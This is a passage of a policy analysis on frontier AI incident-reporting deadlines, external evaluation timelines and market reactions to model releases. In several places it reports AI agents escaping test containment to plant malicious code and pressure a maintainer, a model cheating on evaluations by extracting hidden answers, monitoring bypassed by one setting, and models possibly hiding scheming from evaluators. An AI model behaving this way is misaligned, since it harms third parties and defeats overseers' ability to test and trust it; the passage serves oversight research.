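The reports differ in content as much as in timing. A first report in Europe covers the chain of events, the harm and the victims, what the developer is doing about it, and what it recommends the authorities do. Analysis of the root cause can follow. Reporting forms in California and New York must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Corrections and additions are optional in both states, while in Europe the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is over.

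New York's 72-hour deadline and Europe's five-day deadline for cyberattacks cover different events, so the shorter deadline is not necessarily the stricter rule. In California and New York, theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The only other qualifying event is a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

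If a criminal group copied Heron's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days but might have no duty to tell New York or California. A stolen model can't be recalled, so a warning is most useful in the weeks after the theft. I would fix the states' definition of a reportable incident before shortening any deadline.

### Federal bills and the October 2026 practices

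Federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, neither of which Congress has enacted. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI does much of the work of developing its successors. The reported changes don't include a deadline in days. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress starts in January, it will lapse and Trahan would have to reintroduce it.

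The reworked bill would override only state laws that are less stringent. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York's 72-hour deadline would presumably remain in force. The outcome would be less clear if the federal rule allowed five days but covered stolen weights, because New York's law would have the shorter deadline but the narrower definition of an incident. A court would then have to decide which law was stricter.

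The states have also prepared for a federal rule. California and New York can each designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as their own, which developers can then follow instead. New York requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California has no such requirement, so its officials could learn of incidents only from the federal government or not at all. Illinois's agency must publish a list of equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the list can also cover rules on risk mitigation and audits.

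For now the federal government relies on advice. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test AI agents. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI because an executive order told agencies to change the term, according to ExecutiveGov. It defines an "SI control incident", as summarized in the National Law Review, as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The practices also cover near misses.

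An event can meet this definition even if no one is hurt, so the definition would cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test. The agencies want developers to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, make any reports the law requires, and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA what the agent did and why. The agencies give an order for these steps but don't specify a number of days for completing them.

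The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This exclusion makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but it works less well as a trigger for reporting. A developer may need weeks to find out whether an attacker was involved, and the owner of the compromised system needs to know either way. It would be better for developers to report the incident first and classify it later.

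### What makes a report quick to use

A report that arrives on time can still take weeks to understand if it leaves out how the developer ran its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns a full point on every criterion.

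The paper describes an invented model that scores 47.3% on a biology test in its standard setup, while human experts average 62%. A reader with only those numbers would conclude that the model is well below expert level. With better supporting software, more time and the best of five attempts, the same model scores 63.7%, slightly above the experts. If a report gives both results and describes both setups, the regulator doesn't have to ask for the missing details or risk drawing the wrong conclusion without them.

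Several other criteria save time in the same way. A report should identify the exact version tested, list which safeguards were active, and specify in advance what score would rule a dangerous capability in or out. It should also predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months. Where details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to a third party, such as a government institute, which then publicly vouches for the work.

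One criterion concerns how much time the developer's safety team had to consider the results before deployment. A vague statement earns half a point, and full credit requires a rough figure. In the example text, testing ended by 23 December, the team discussed the results from 1 to 15 January, and the developer released the model publicly on 25 January.

This figure is a useful starting estimate of the comprehension delay for designing a review window. If the test designers needed two weeks to interpret the results, a regulator seeing them for the first time will probably need at least as long. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases allowed only hours or days. But the criterion gives credit for disclosing the time allowed and sets no minimum, so a company that discloses that it allowed six hours gets full credit.

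The standard also grades only the reporting, so a bad test can still do well if it is clearly described. It covers benchmarks better than it covers experiments with human volunteers. Its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

The legal requirements vary widely in how close they come to this. The European model report must include all relevant test results, the methods, comparisons with human performance where they apply, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. California and New York require large developers to publish only summaries of their risk assessments and results. A smaller frontier developer can comply by disclosing a contact method, a release date, the supported languages and a few similar items, and an official could not judge from these whether the model was dangerous.

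### Heron from release to an incident

Suppose a large developer that has signed the European Code releases Heron in Europe and the United States on Wednesday 3 March 2027 (day 0). It publishes one transparency report for the three states and sends the AI Office an interim report.

On day 12 a customer's Heron agent abandons its task, breaks into a Belgian hospital's network and changes the settings on some equipment, injuring a patient. Staff disconnect the network the same day and assume the attackers were human. On day 15 the hospital's security contractor traces the attack to Heron and tells the developer about the attack and the injury. The developer finishes its own investigation on day 22. It sends each report on the last day permitted for it.

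| Day | Event | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release | The public gets summaries of the developer's risk assessments; the AI Office also gets its reasons for accepting the risks |
| 12 | Break-in | The hospital knows about the attack, but not about Heron's part in it |
| 15 | Contractor's call | The developer learns of the attack and the injury |
| 18 | 72-hour deadline | New York's AI office, and the emergency agency and attorney general in Illinois, learn of the incident |
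| 20 | Five-day deadline | The AI Office learns of the incident |
| 21 | End of the 15 business days | The AI Office gets Heron's test results and a description of its safeguards |
| 30 or 37 | 15-day deadline | California's Office of Emergency Services learns of the incident |
| 48 | Four weeks after the first European report | The AI Office gets an update |

The AI Office learns of the break-in the day before it receives the test results that might have revealed the risk. California learns of it at least 12 days after New York, even though both laws define the incident identically. The second date, day 37, applies if "discovery" means the end of the developer's investigation. New York's office is allowed to share its report with other governments, which could eliminate the gap, but it doesn't have to.

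Six days pass before any government knows, and for the first three the developer doesn't know either. If the developer's own monitoring had identified the attack and the injury on day 12, New York would have known by day 15. If the agent had still been inside the hospital's network on day 15, the 24-hour rule would have applied, and the developer would have had to alert a suitable authority by day 16.

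The public may learn of the attack from the hospital or the press. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The two states' next annual summaries are due from 1 January 2028, more than nine months after the break-in, and will contain only anonymised and combined information.

### How the deadlines can fail

A deadline that starts at discovery gives developers a reason to monitor less, because better monitoring means they have to report sooner. New York's "reasonable belief" wording helps, because a developer can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. However, the act also allows 72 hours from a "determination" and doesn't say which of the two dates governs, so a developer could argue for the later one. Illinois, in Skadden's account, avoids this ambiguity by using only the reasonable-belief test.

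The European Code goes further by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in police and media reports, social media and research papers. A legislator could also start the deadline when a developer *should* have known about an incident. The tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that the October practices recommend could help prove when that was, since they could record when the first alarm went off.

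Fines for missing a deadline are small relative to developers' revenue. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent for a company racing to release a model, but confidential reports produce very little of it.

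Confidentiality also means that nobody else will read a report if officials don't. Keeping the reports confidential makes sense because they may describe weaknesses that attackers could use, and because developers will write more frankly if competitors can't read them. California's emergency office and New York's AI office must review the incident reports that developers send them, but neither law sets a deadline for the review. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its office, so the office should be able to hire staff. The voluntary federal reports go partly to CAISI, which has far fewer resources.

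A deadline for officials would be an easy remedy. The law could give them two working days to acknowledge an incident report and decide whether it needs urgent action. It could also require them to publish each quarter how many reports they had received and how many they had read. Publishing those totals would expose a backlog long before an annual summary did, without revealing any company's weaknesses.

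## How much evaluators can establish in a given number of days

Outside evaluators have to test a model themselves to check the findings its developer reports to a regulator. Testing takes several steps, and adding people or computers barely shortens some of them.

### The steps of an external evaluation

Evaluators first agree on terms with the developer, which then gives them access to the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

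Evaluators also have to contain the model while they test it. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July 2026. AI agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during a routine cyber test. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that they had also invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute is now tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to SecurityBrief UK. An evaluator can build such protections and agree a standard contract before a model arrives. Hiring more evaluators once the review has begun won't make the developer's engineers open the connection to the model any sooner.

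The *first runs* come next and show whether the tests work on this model at all. Brundage and colleagues list many ways the tests can fail. Some software faults appear only after hours of running, and very large models can be so slow that the connection times out. Developers sometimes swap in a weaker version without telling anyone when their servers are busy. More staff can diagnose a fault faster, but a fault that appears after six hours still takes six hours to reproduce.

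The next step is *elicitation*, in which evaluators study why the model failed a task, change the prompts or tools, and run it again. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice, requires evaluations to at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Several people can try different ideas at once, but they need the results of each attempt before they can improve on it.

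Better access can shorten this step. Suppose evaluators want to know how often a model gives a particular one-word answer, and the true rate is 10%. If they can see only the answers, estimating the rate to within three percentage points takes about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.03^2} \approx 384 \text{ samples}$$

If the developer also lets evaluators see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, they can read the figure directly.

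Evaluators can test safeguards at the same time as they run the long tasks, whose timing is worked out below. In safeguard testing, they attack the version intended for the public. Extra staff help a lot because attackers can work in parallel. However, the developer may fix a weakness they find, and then someone has to test the fix. If a week passes without a successful attack, it may only mean that the attackers weren't skilled enough.

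*Analysis* means reading what the model did as well as counting its successes. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher of agent evaluations, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake on the way, which only someone who read all the steps would notice. When METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse. They delegated much of this work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

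The last steps are discussion with the developer and the write-up. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the team was checking only for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Evaluators can't speed up a review by the developer's lawyers, but a contract could set a deadline.

Suppose a team evaluates Heron, the invented model from earlier, and takes the steps one after another. The lengths below are also invented.

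| Step | Business days | With twice the staff and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Access and security | 3 | 3 |
| First runs | 2 | 2 |
| Elicitation | 5 | 4 |
| Long tasks | 6 | 3 |
| Safeguard testing | 4 | 2 |
| Analysis | 4 | 3 |
| Discussion with the developer | 3 | 3 |
| Write-up | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 22 |

Doubling the resources saves eight days, about a quarter of the total. Setting up access before the review window opens would save another three days and cost very little.

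### How long tasks limit the schedule

Suppose evaluators have 20 tasks, the model takes 16 hours over each attempt, and they run every task five times to get a usable estimate. One round then takes

$$20 \times 5 \times 16 = 1{,}600 \text{ hours of running}$$

Evaluators will probably need more than one round of testing. The table allows for three, with better tools in the second and a fault in the tests corrected before the third.

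| Attempts running at once | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 days | 200 days |
| 5 | 13 days | 40 days |
| 20 | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 16 hours | 2 days |

These are calendar days, with the computers running day and night. Running 20 attempts at a time instead of one makes an impossible schedule easy to meet. Going beyond 100 saves no more time, because every attempt has already started and each still takes 16 hours. The developer's limit on requests may keep evaluators far below that number, so a promise of 30 days' access is worth little if it allows only five attempts at once.

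The 16 hours here are the model's running time, which can differ greatly from the human time that evaluators usually quote. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't measure continuous running. In one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a task that could take a human expert about 12 hours, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today, which makes the model about 70 times faster. If that ratio held for every task, a model would need about 23 hours to do 1,600 hours of human work, even with one attempt at a time. But some tasks include waiting for a program to compile or a small model to train, and those waits don't get shorter when the model being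 tested works faster.

Human time matters when evaluators need new tasks. They can only find out that a task takes an expert 16 hours by having an expert do it, which takes two working days for each person who tries. Extra computing for the model under test doesn't shorten that time.

A shortage of tasks also limits how precise the result can be. If a model succeeds in half of 100 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. But if evaluators run five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the attempts aren't independent, because those at the same task tend to turn out alike. In the extreme case where they always agree, the evaluators have only 20 separate results, so the margin grows to about 22 points, and more attempts at the same tasks won't reduce it. AISI has released a tool called optstop that avoids wasted attempts by stopping tests once their estimates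 are precise or stable enough and continuing where uncertainty is high.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an evaluation can fail to produce an estimate for reasons that more running time wouldn't fix. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

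| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Running the same tasks again would probably have produced more cheating. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, which people need time to write.

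METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reviewer can reasonably do the same under a deadline, as long as the report makes clear which conclusions rest on the reviewer's own tests and which on the developer's numbers.

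### The 20-business-day minimum and actual practice

The European Code requires developers to give both internal and external evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because the figure is an example, a developer could argue that a particular test needs less time.

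The 30-day American period contains 20 to 22 business days. If American reviewers spent the European minimum of 20 business days on testing and analysis, they would have at most two left for talking to the developer and writing up their findings.

The Code doesn't require external evaluators for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. A developer can also go without them if an early search finds nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days, the same length as the evaluation.

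In practice evaluators usually get less time. Brundage and colleagues find that assessment periods rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days, compared with months for certification in aviation or nuclear safety. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found no developer that had given external evaluators more than 20 business days. It reports that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

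In one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of a model's abilities. They usually can't design new methods, build special software for the model or re-run failed tests. With longer access, they can do all three, but the developer has to supervise them for longer and may have to delay the release. The model is also more likely to change during a longer test.

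This comparison rests on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. Evaluators almost certainly find more when they have more time, but how much more is a guess. The comparison would be much stronger if someone gave two equally skilled teams the same model, one for a week and the other for a month, and compared their findings.

A developer that can't give evaluators four weeks can partly compensate by giving them better information or deeper access, such as the word probabilities mentioned above. But evaluators with only a few days may not have time to read extra documents. Some flaws, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, are also very hard to find from the outside, however long the evaluators have.

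### Fixed, open-ended and continuous access

All of these periods have an end date, which makes them easy to plan, but the two sides have to choose the length before the evaluators know what they will find. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI's offices for the Hugging Face investigation and spent six. OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that the evaluators could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had to report with those questions unanswered. Even with the extra days, they couldn't query the model involved.

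With open-ended access, evaluators continue until they have met agreed criteria, such as finishing a set of tests or answering each question to a stated level of confidence. This gives them time to investigate unexpected findings. Without clear criteria, though, they may continue long after they have stopped learning much, and a developer waiting to release a model has an incentive to argue that they have seen enough. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest setting a maximum length or requiring both sides to agree to any extension. A maximum is better for a review before release, because a developer could otherwise end the review by refusing an extension.

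Under continuous access, evaluators work inside the company all year, as US federal inspectors do in slaughterhouses and nuclear plants. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has promised to do so on an ongoing basis. Charnock, Williams and colleagues favour this approach because companies change their internal systems so often that findings soon become outdated. Its drawbacks are that both sides must commit staff permanently and that evaluators may grow too close to the people they are checking.

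Experience so far is limited but encouraging. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR reported that some weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

Continuous access would also help evaluators catch signs of scheming that a model shows partway through training but later learns to hide. No amount of testing on the finished model can solve this problem. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators who see only the final version have no earlier results to compare it with. With continuous access, they could test saved copies while training continues, so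 this work needn't delay a release.

A review period would still be necessary, because resident evaluators would need time with each new model and officials would need a date by which to decide. But the evaluators would already have security clearances, contracts and knowledge of the company's systems, so they could spend nearly all of a 20-day period on tests.

### When evaluators tested and when they published

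The date on a published evaluation is a poor guide to how long the testing took. For most of the 2026 evaluations below, the public record gives only the latest date testing could have ended.

| Evaluation | Testing | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on an early Claude Mythos Preview | March | 8 May |
| AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | Before 30 April | Before 30 April |
| AISI on GPT-5.5 | By 30 April | 30 April |
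| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | By 26 June | 26 June |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | After 16 June | Probably by August |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | July and August | 26 August |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | By 8 September | 28 September |

METR's public tracker of time horizons lists a figure of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Even if METR finished testing on the last day of March, 38 days passed before the figure appeared there, a month after Anthropic announced the model.

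In AISI's two spring evaluations, GPT-5.5 succeeded at the institute's hardest cyber tasks 71.4% of the time on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, Digital Today reports. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The 2.8-point gap is too small to show much about which model is better at hacking. It is more useful for a regulator to know that two companies had reached this level.

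In the Astra evaluation, the model carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI published its full account on 28 September, but the security company Socket had already described the test in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by 8 September, five days after the model's limited release. The institute's account therefore came at least 20 days after testing ended. Outside researchers had to wait that long for the institute's explanation, though officials with access to the results could use them sooner.

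Evaluators can publish much faster when they have to. AISI detected its agents' break-out attempt on 28 July and had made it public by 6 August, nine days later. An incident report is simpler than an evaluation, and AISI was reporting on its own systems, so it presumably didn't need a developer's approval for most of the report.

### How many evaluators there are

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI safety. These organisations also have a fraction of the developers' computing power and tools. Before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used both human attackers and large-scale automated testing in what it calls its most extensive evaluation period yet. An outside team with a few weeks and a limited number of requests can check parts of such work but can't repeat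 it.

The shortage of evaluators matters most when several companies release models at about the same time. If AISI has to divide one team between two models, each model gets about ten days of work in a 20-day period. A law can lengthen the period immediately, but training more evaluators takes years.

The American centre is in the weakest position. CAISI's $10 million a year has to cover salaries and everything else. The AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face incident cost $400,000, which would have used 4% of that budget. The centre has also lost staff. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, is now also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House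 office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope the connection will bring more money.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, is therefore probably among the last it published. The centre may still be testing models and passing the results to officials, but outsiders can no longer check its methods, and other evaluators can't learn from its mistakes.

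Europe has the legal powers but also needs more people. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They recommended following the example of AISI, which had recruited from the leading AI companies by approaching candidates directly, hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries.

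### What a reviewer could claim after 5, 20, 30 and 60 days

Evaluators can establish that a model is dangerous with one successful attack, even on the second day of a review. Showing that it isn't dangerous takes far longer, because they have to rule out that it has a dangerous ability their tests failed to bring out. The right length for a review therefore depends on which of these the regulator needs them to show.

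The table is a judgement based on the arithmetic and cases above, because nobody has measured these limits directly. It counts business days and assumes that the team has its tests ready, enough computing power to run 20 attempts at once, and working access, as defined earlier, from the first day. A team with less should expect to establish less in every window.

| Business days | What a reviewer could responsibly claim | What would still be unsupported |
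|---|---|---|
| 5 | The model's scores on existing tests in a basic set-up, and any dangerous ability that evaluators saw for themselves | That the model lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards would stop a skilled attacker |
| 20 | Estimates from prepared tests after several rounds of elicitation, a list of safeguard weaknesses, and whether the developer's main results hold up | Conclusions that need new kinds of test, or precise estimates from a small number of long tasks |
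| 30 | The same findings after re-running failed tests, checking the developer's repairs and hearing its objections, in a finished report | That the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| 60 | Results from newly designed tests with human comparisons, and a reasoned case that a particular dangerous ability is unlikely under stated conditions | How the model will behave with tools and users that appear only after release |

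More time won't close the last gap in the table. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release can't fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex social and technical surroundings. METR raises a more specific worry that a future model that seems better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

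Thirty business days take six calendar weeks. The American period is only 30 calendar days, so a reviewer can establish no more than the second row describes. That is a respectable result if the tests are ready on the first day. If evaluators spend the first two weeks on contracts, secure computers and software faults, they will have about ten business days left and should claim little more than the first row allows.

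Five days may still be enough for a minor update to a model that the same team tested a month earlier, since the containment and tests already exist and the old scores provide a comparison. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues keep their minimum of 20 business days even for minor updates and low-risk models, for which they reserve their lowest level of access. Their caution makes sense when the developer alone decides what counts as minor. If evaluators could extend the five days to 20 whenever an early result surprised them, most reviews would stay short and there would be time to examine the few worrying updates properly.

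## How fast financial markets react to technical and other disclosures

An official who receives a system card on time still has to work out what it means, and agencies rarely record when officials have done so. Investors' reactions are easier to date, because a company's share price moves publicly when enough of them decide that a new model changes what the company is worth. The timing of these moves gives a rough idea of the comprehension delay, the time between publication and understanding, for readers who can afford expert advice and lose money by being late.

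### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists allow for this with an event study, which compares what a share did after some news with what it would probably have done otherwise. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses the standard formula:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

$R_{it}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares on day $t$, meaning the percentage change in their price, and $R_{mt}$ is the return on the whole market that day. The term in brackets is the predicted return. Economists estimate $\alpha_i$ (the share's usual drift) and $\beta_i$ (how strongly it usually moves with the market) from an earlier period. Gong uses roughly the 120th to the 20th trading day before the event. The difference between the actual and predicted returns is the abnormal return, and adding it up over the chosen window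 of days gives the cumulative abnormal return:

$$CAR_i = \sum_{t=\tau_1}^{\tau_2} AR_{it}$$

Suppose a hypothetical chipmaker has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1.5$. On the day of a model release, the market falls 2%, so the predicted return is −3%. The share falls 8%, so the abnormal return is −5%. The next day, the market rises 1%, so the predicted return is +1.5%. The share rises 0.5%, so the abnormal return is −1%. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −6%.

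Economists can estimate the delay in a market's reaction by comparing abnormal returns over a short window and a long one. If the abnormal returns keep adding up for several days, some investors were probably still working out what the release meant. They may also have been responding to other events, which becomes more likely as the window gets longer.

### DeepSeek R1 and the wait until 27 January

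The best-known case is the release of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market reaction to R1 with the reaction to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released 18 months later. Taboga is an economist at the Bank of Italy, writing in a personal capacity.

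DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill usage), while OpenAI charged $60 for the same number from o1-preview, about 27 times as much.

US stock markets were closed for a holiday that day, so investors could first trade on the news on 21 January. The big fall came four trading days later, on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value, or roughly $590 billion. According to Taboga, prices moved only after the first adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store.

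Some of the information behind the fall was older than R1. Investors sold chip shares because DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model very cheaply, which suggested that AI companies would need fewer chips than analysts had assumed. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Stanford's AI Index put the computing cost of GPT-4 at about $79 million. DeepSeek had published its figure in a technical report on 27 December 2024, so a 30-day review window that opened that day would have closed on 26 January, the day before the fall.

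Four trading days is a better estimate of the market's delay than the whole month, because nobody outside DeepSeek could know in December that the cheap base model would lead to a competitor for o1. That became public with R1's release on 20 January. But anyone who had read the December report carefully could have understood R1's significance on the day it came out.

The fall also shows when investors changed their minds, which isn't necessarily when they understood the release. The research firm SemiAnalysis published doubts about DeepSeek's cost claims on 31 January. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a technical assessment, is dated 4 February, eight days after the fall. Demand for chips kept growing, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Investors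 who expected demand to shrink were wrong, although cheaper models may have slowed its growth.

### Kimi K3 and the immediate reaction

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Taboga describes the market's reaction as almost immediate. The table gives his figures for the main indices and some of the companies. Each figure is the change from the last closing price before the fall to the closing price at the end of the window, which was one trading session for R1 and two for K3.

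| | DeepSeek R1 (27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (16–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |

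The delay was therefore four trading days for R1 and at most one for K3.

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. K3 was close to the best American models in ability and was not especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly four times as much as on xAI's cheaper Grok 4.5. Investors learned little from it about the demand for chips, but they did learn that Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had a strong new competitor. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop AI models but have other large businesses, and their shares either rose or fell only slightly.

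Taboga doesn't treat these figures as estimates of what the releases caused, or even as upper limits, because other news could have deepened the falls or hidden part of them. Both windows were in an earnings season, when companies report their profits. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. The figures are plain price changes, without the adjustment in the formula above.

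As a rough adjustment, suppose Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the S&P 500, with no drift. The index fell 1.5% in each window, so Nvidia's expected fall was 3% both times. That leaves an abnormal return of −14% for R1 and only −1.6% for K3. The R1 figure probably slightly understates the abnormal fall, because Nvidia is itself a large part of the index. An ordinary bad week for chip companies could account for the K3 figure. The evidence of a fast reaction to K3 comes mainly from the Chinese developers, whose shares fell far more than the general market could explain.

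The choice of windows is a bigger problem for studying timing. Taboga took them from market commentary and calls their exact boundaries somewhat arbitrary. Commentators had identified those days because prices moved on them, so a large fall inside the window is to be expected. The figures would not capture an investor who understood R1 on 21 January and quietly sold some Nvidia shares.

### Why the second reaction was faster

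One explanation is that R1's technical content took investors time to understand. They had to connect a training cost in a research report to the number of chips other companies would buy, and then to Nvidia's future profits. With K3, Zhipu's shareholders only had to see that a rival had a better model.

Evidence from social media partly supports this. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted posts mentioning DeepSeek in 17 Bluesky communities. Posting rose slightly soon after 20 January in the communities closest to AI work, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, but stayed largely flat in the others until 27 January.

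Huynh and colleagues also estimated how quickly people started posting about DeepSeek on 27 January if nobody they followed was already doing so. This rate was 342 times its usual level among economists but only 19 times among AI researchers, presumably because more of the researchers had already been discussing DeepSeek. People with the right background therefore noticed R1 about a week before most others did. However, posting about a model is a sign of attention but only weak evidence of understanding, and these users weren't necessarily investors.

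The difficulty of the material can't be the whole explanation, because R1's price list was as easy to read as K3's. Investors could compare $2.19 with $60 without understanding machine learning. If they had been watching for cheap Chinese models, they could have reacted to the price alone on 21 January.

Another possible explanation is that investors may have started watching Chinese releases only after the losses of January 2025. After Nvidia's fall, any fund with large holdings in AI companies had good reason to have someone follow these releases. This is plausible, but two cases can't establish it. A better test would measure the reaction to every major Chinese release between R1 and K3, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July 2025 and DeepSeek's V3.2 that December. If investors had learned from R1, they should have reacted quickly from the first of these releases onwards.

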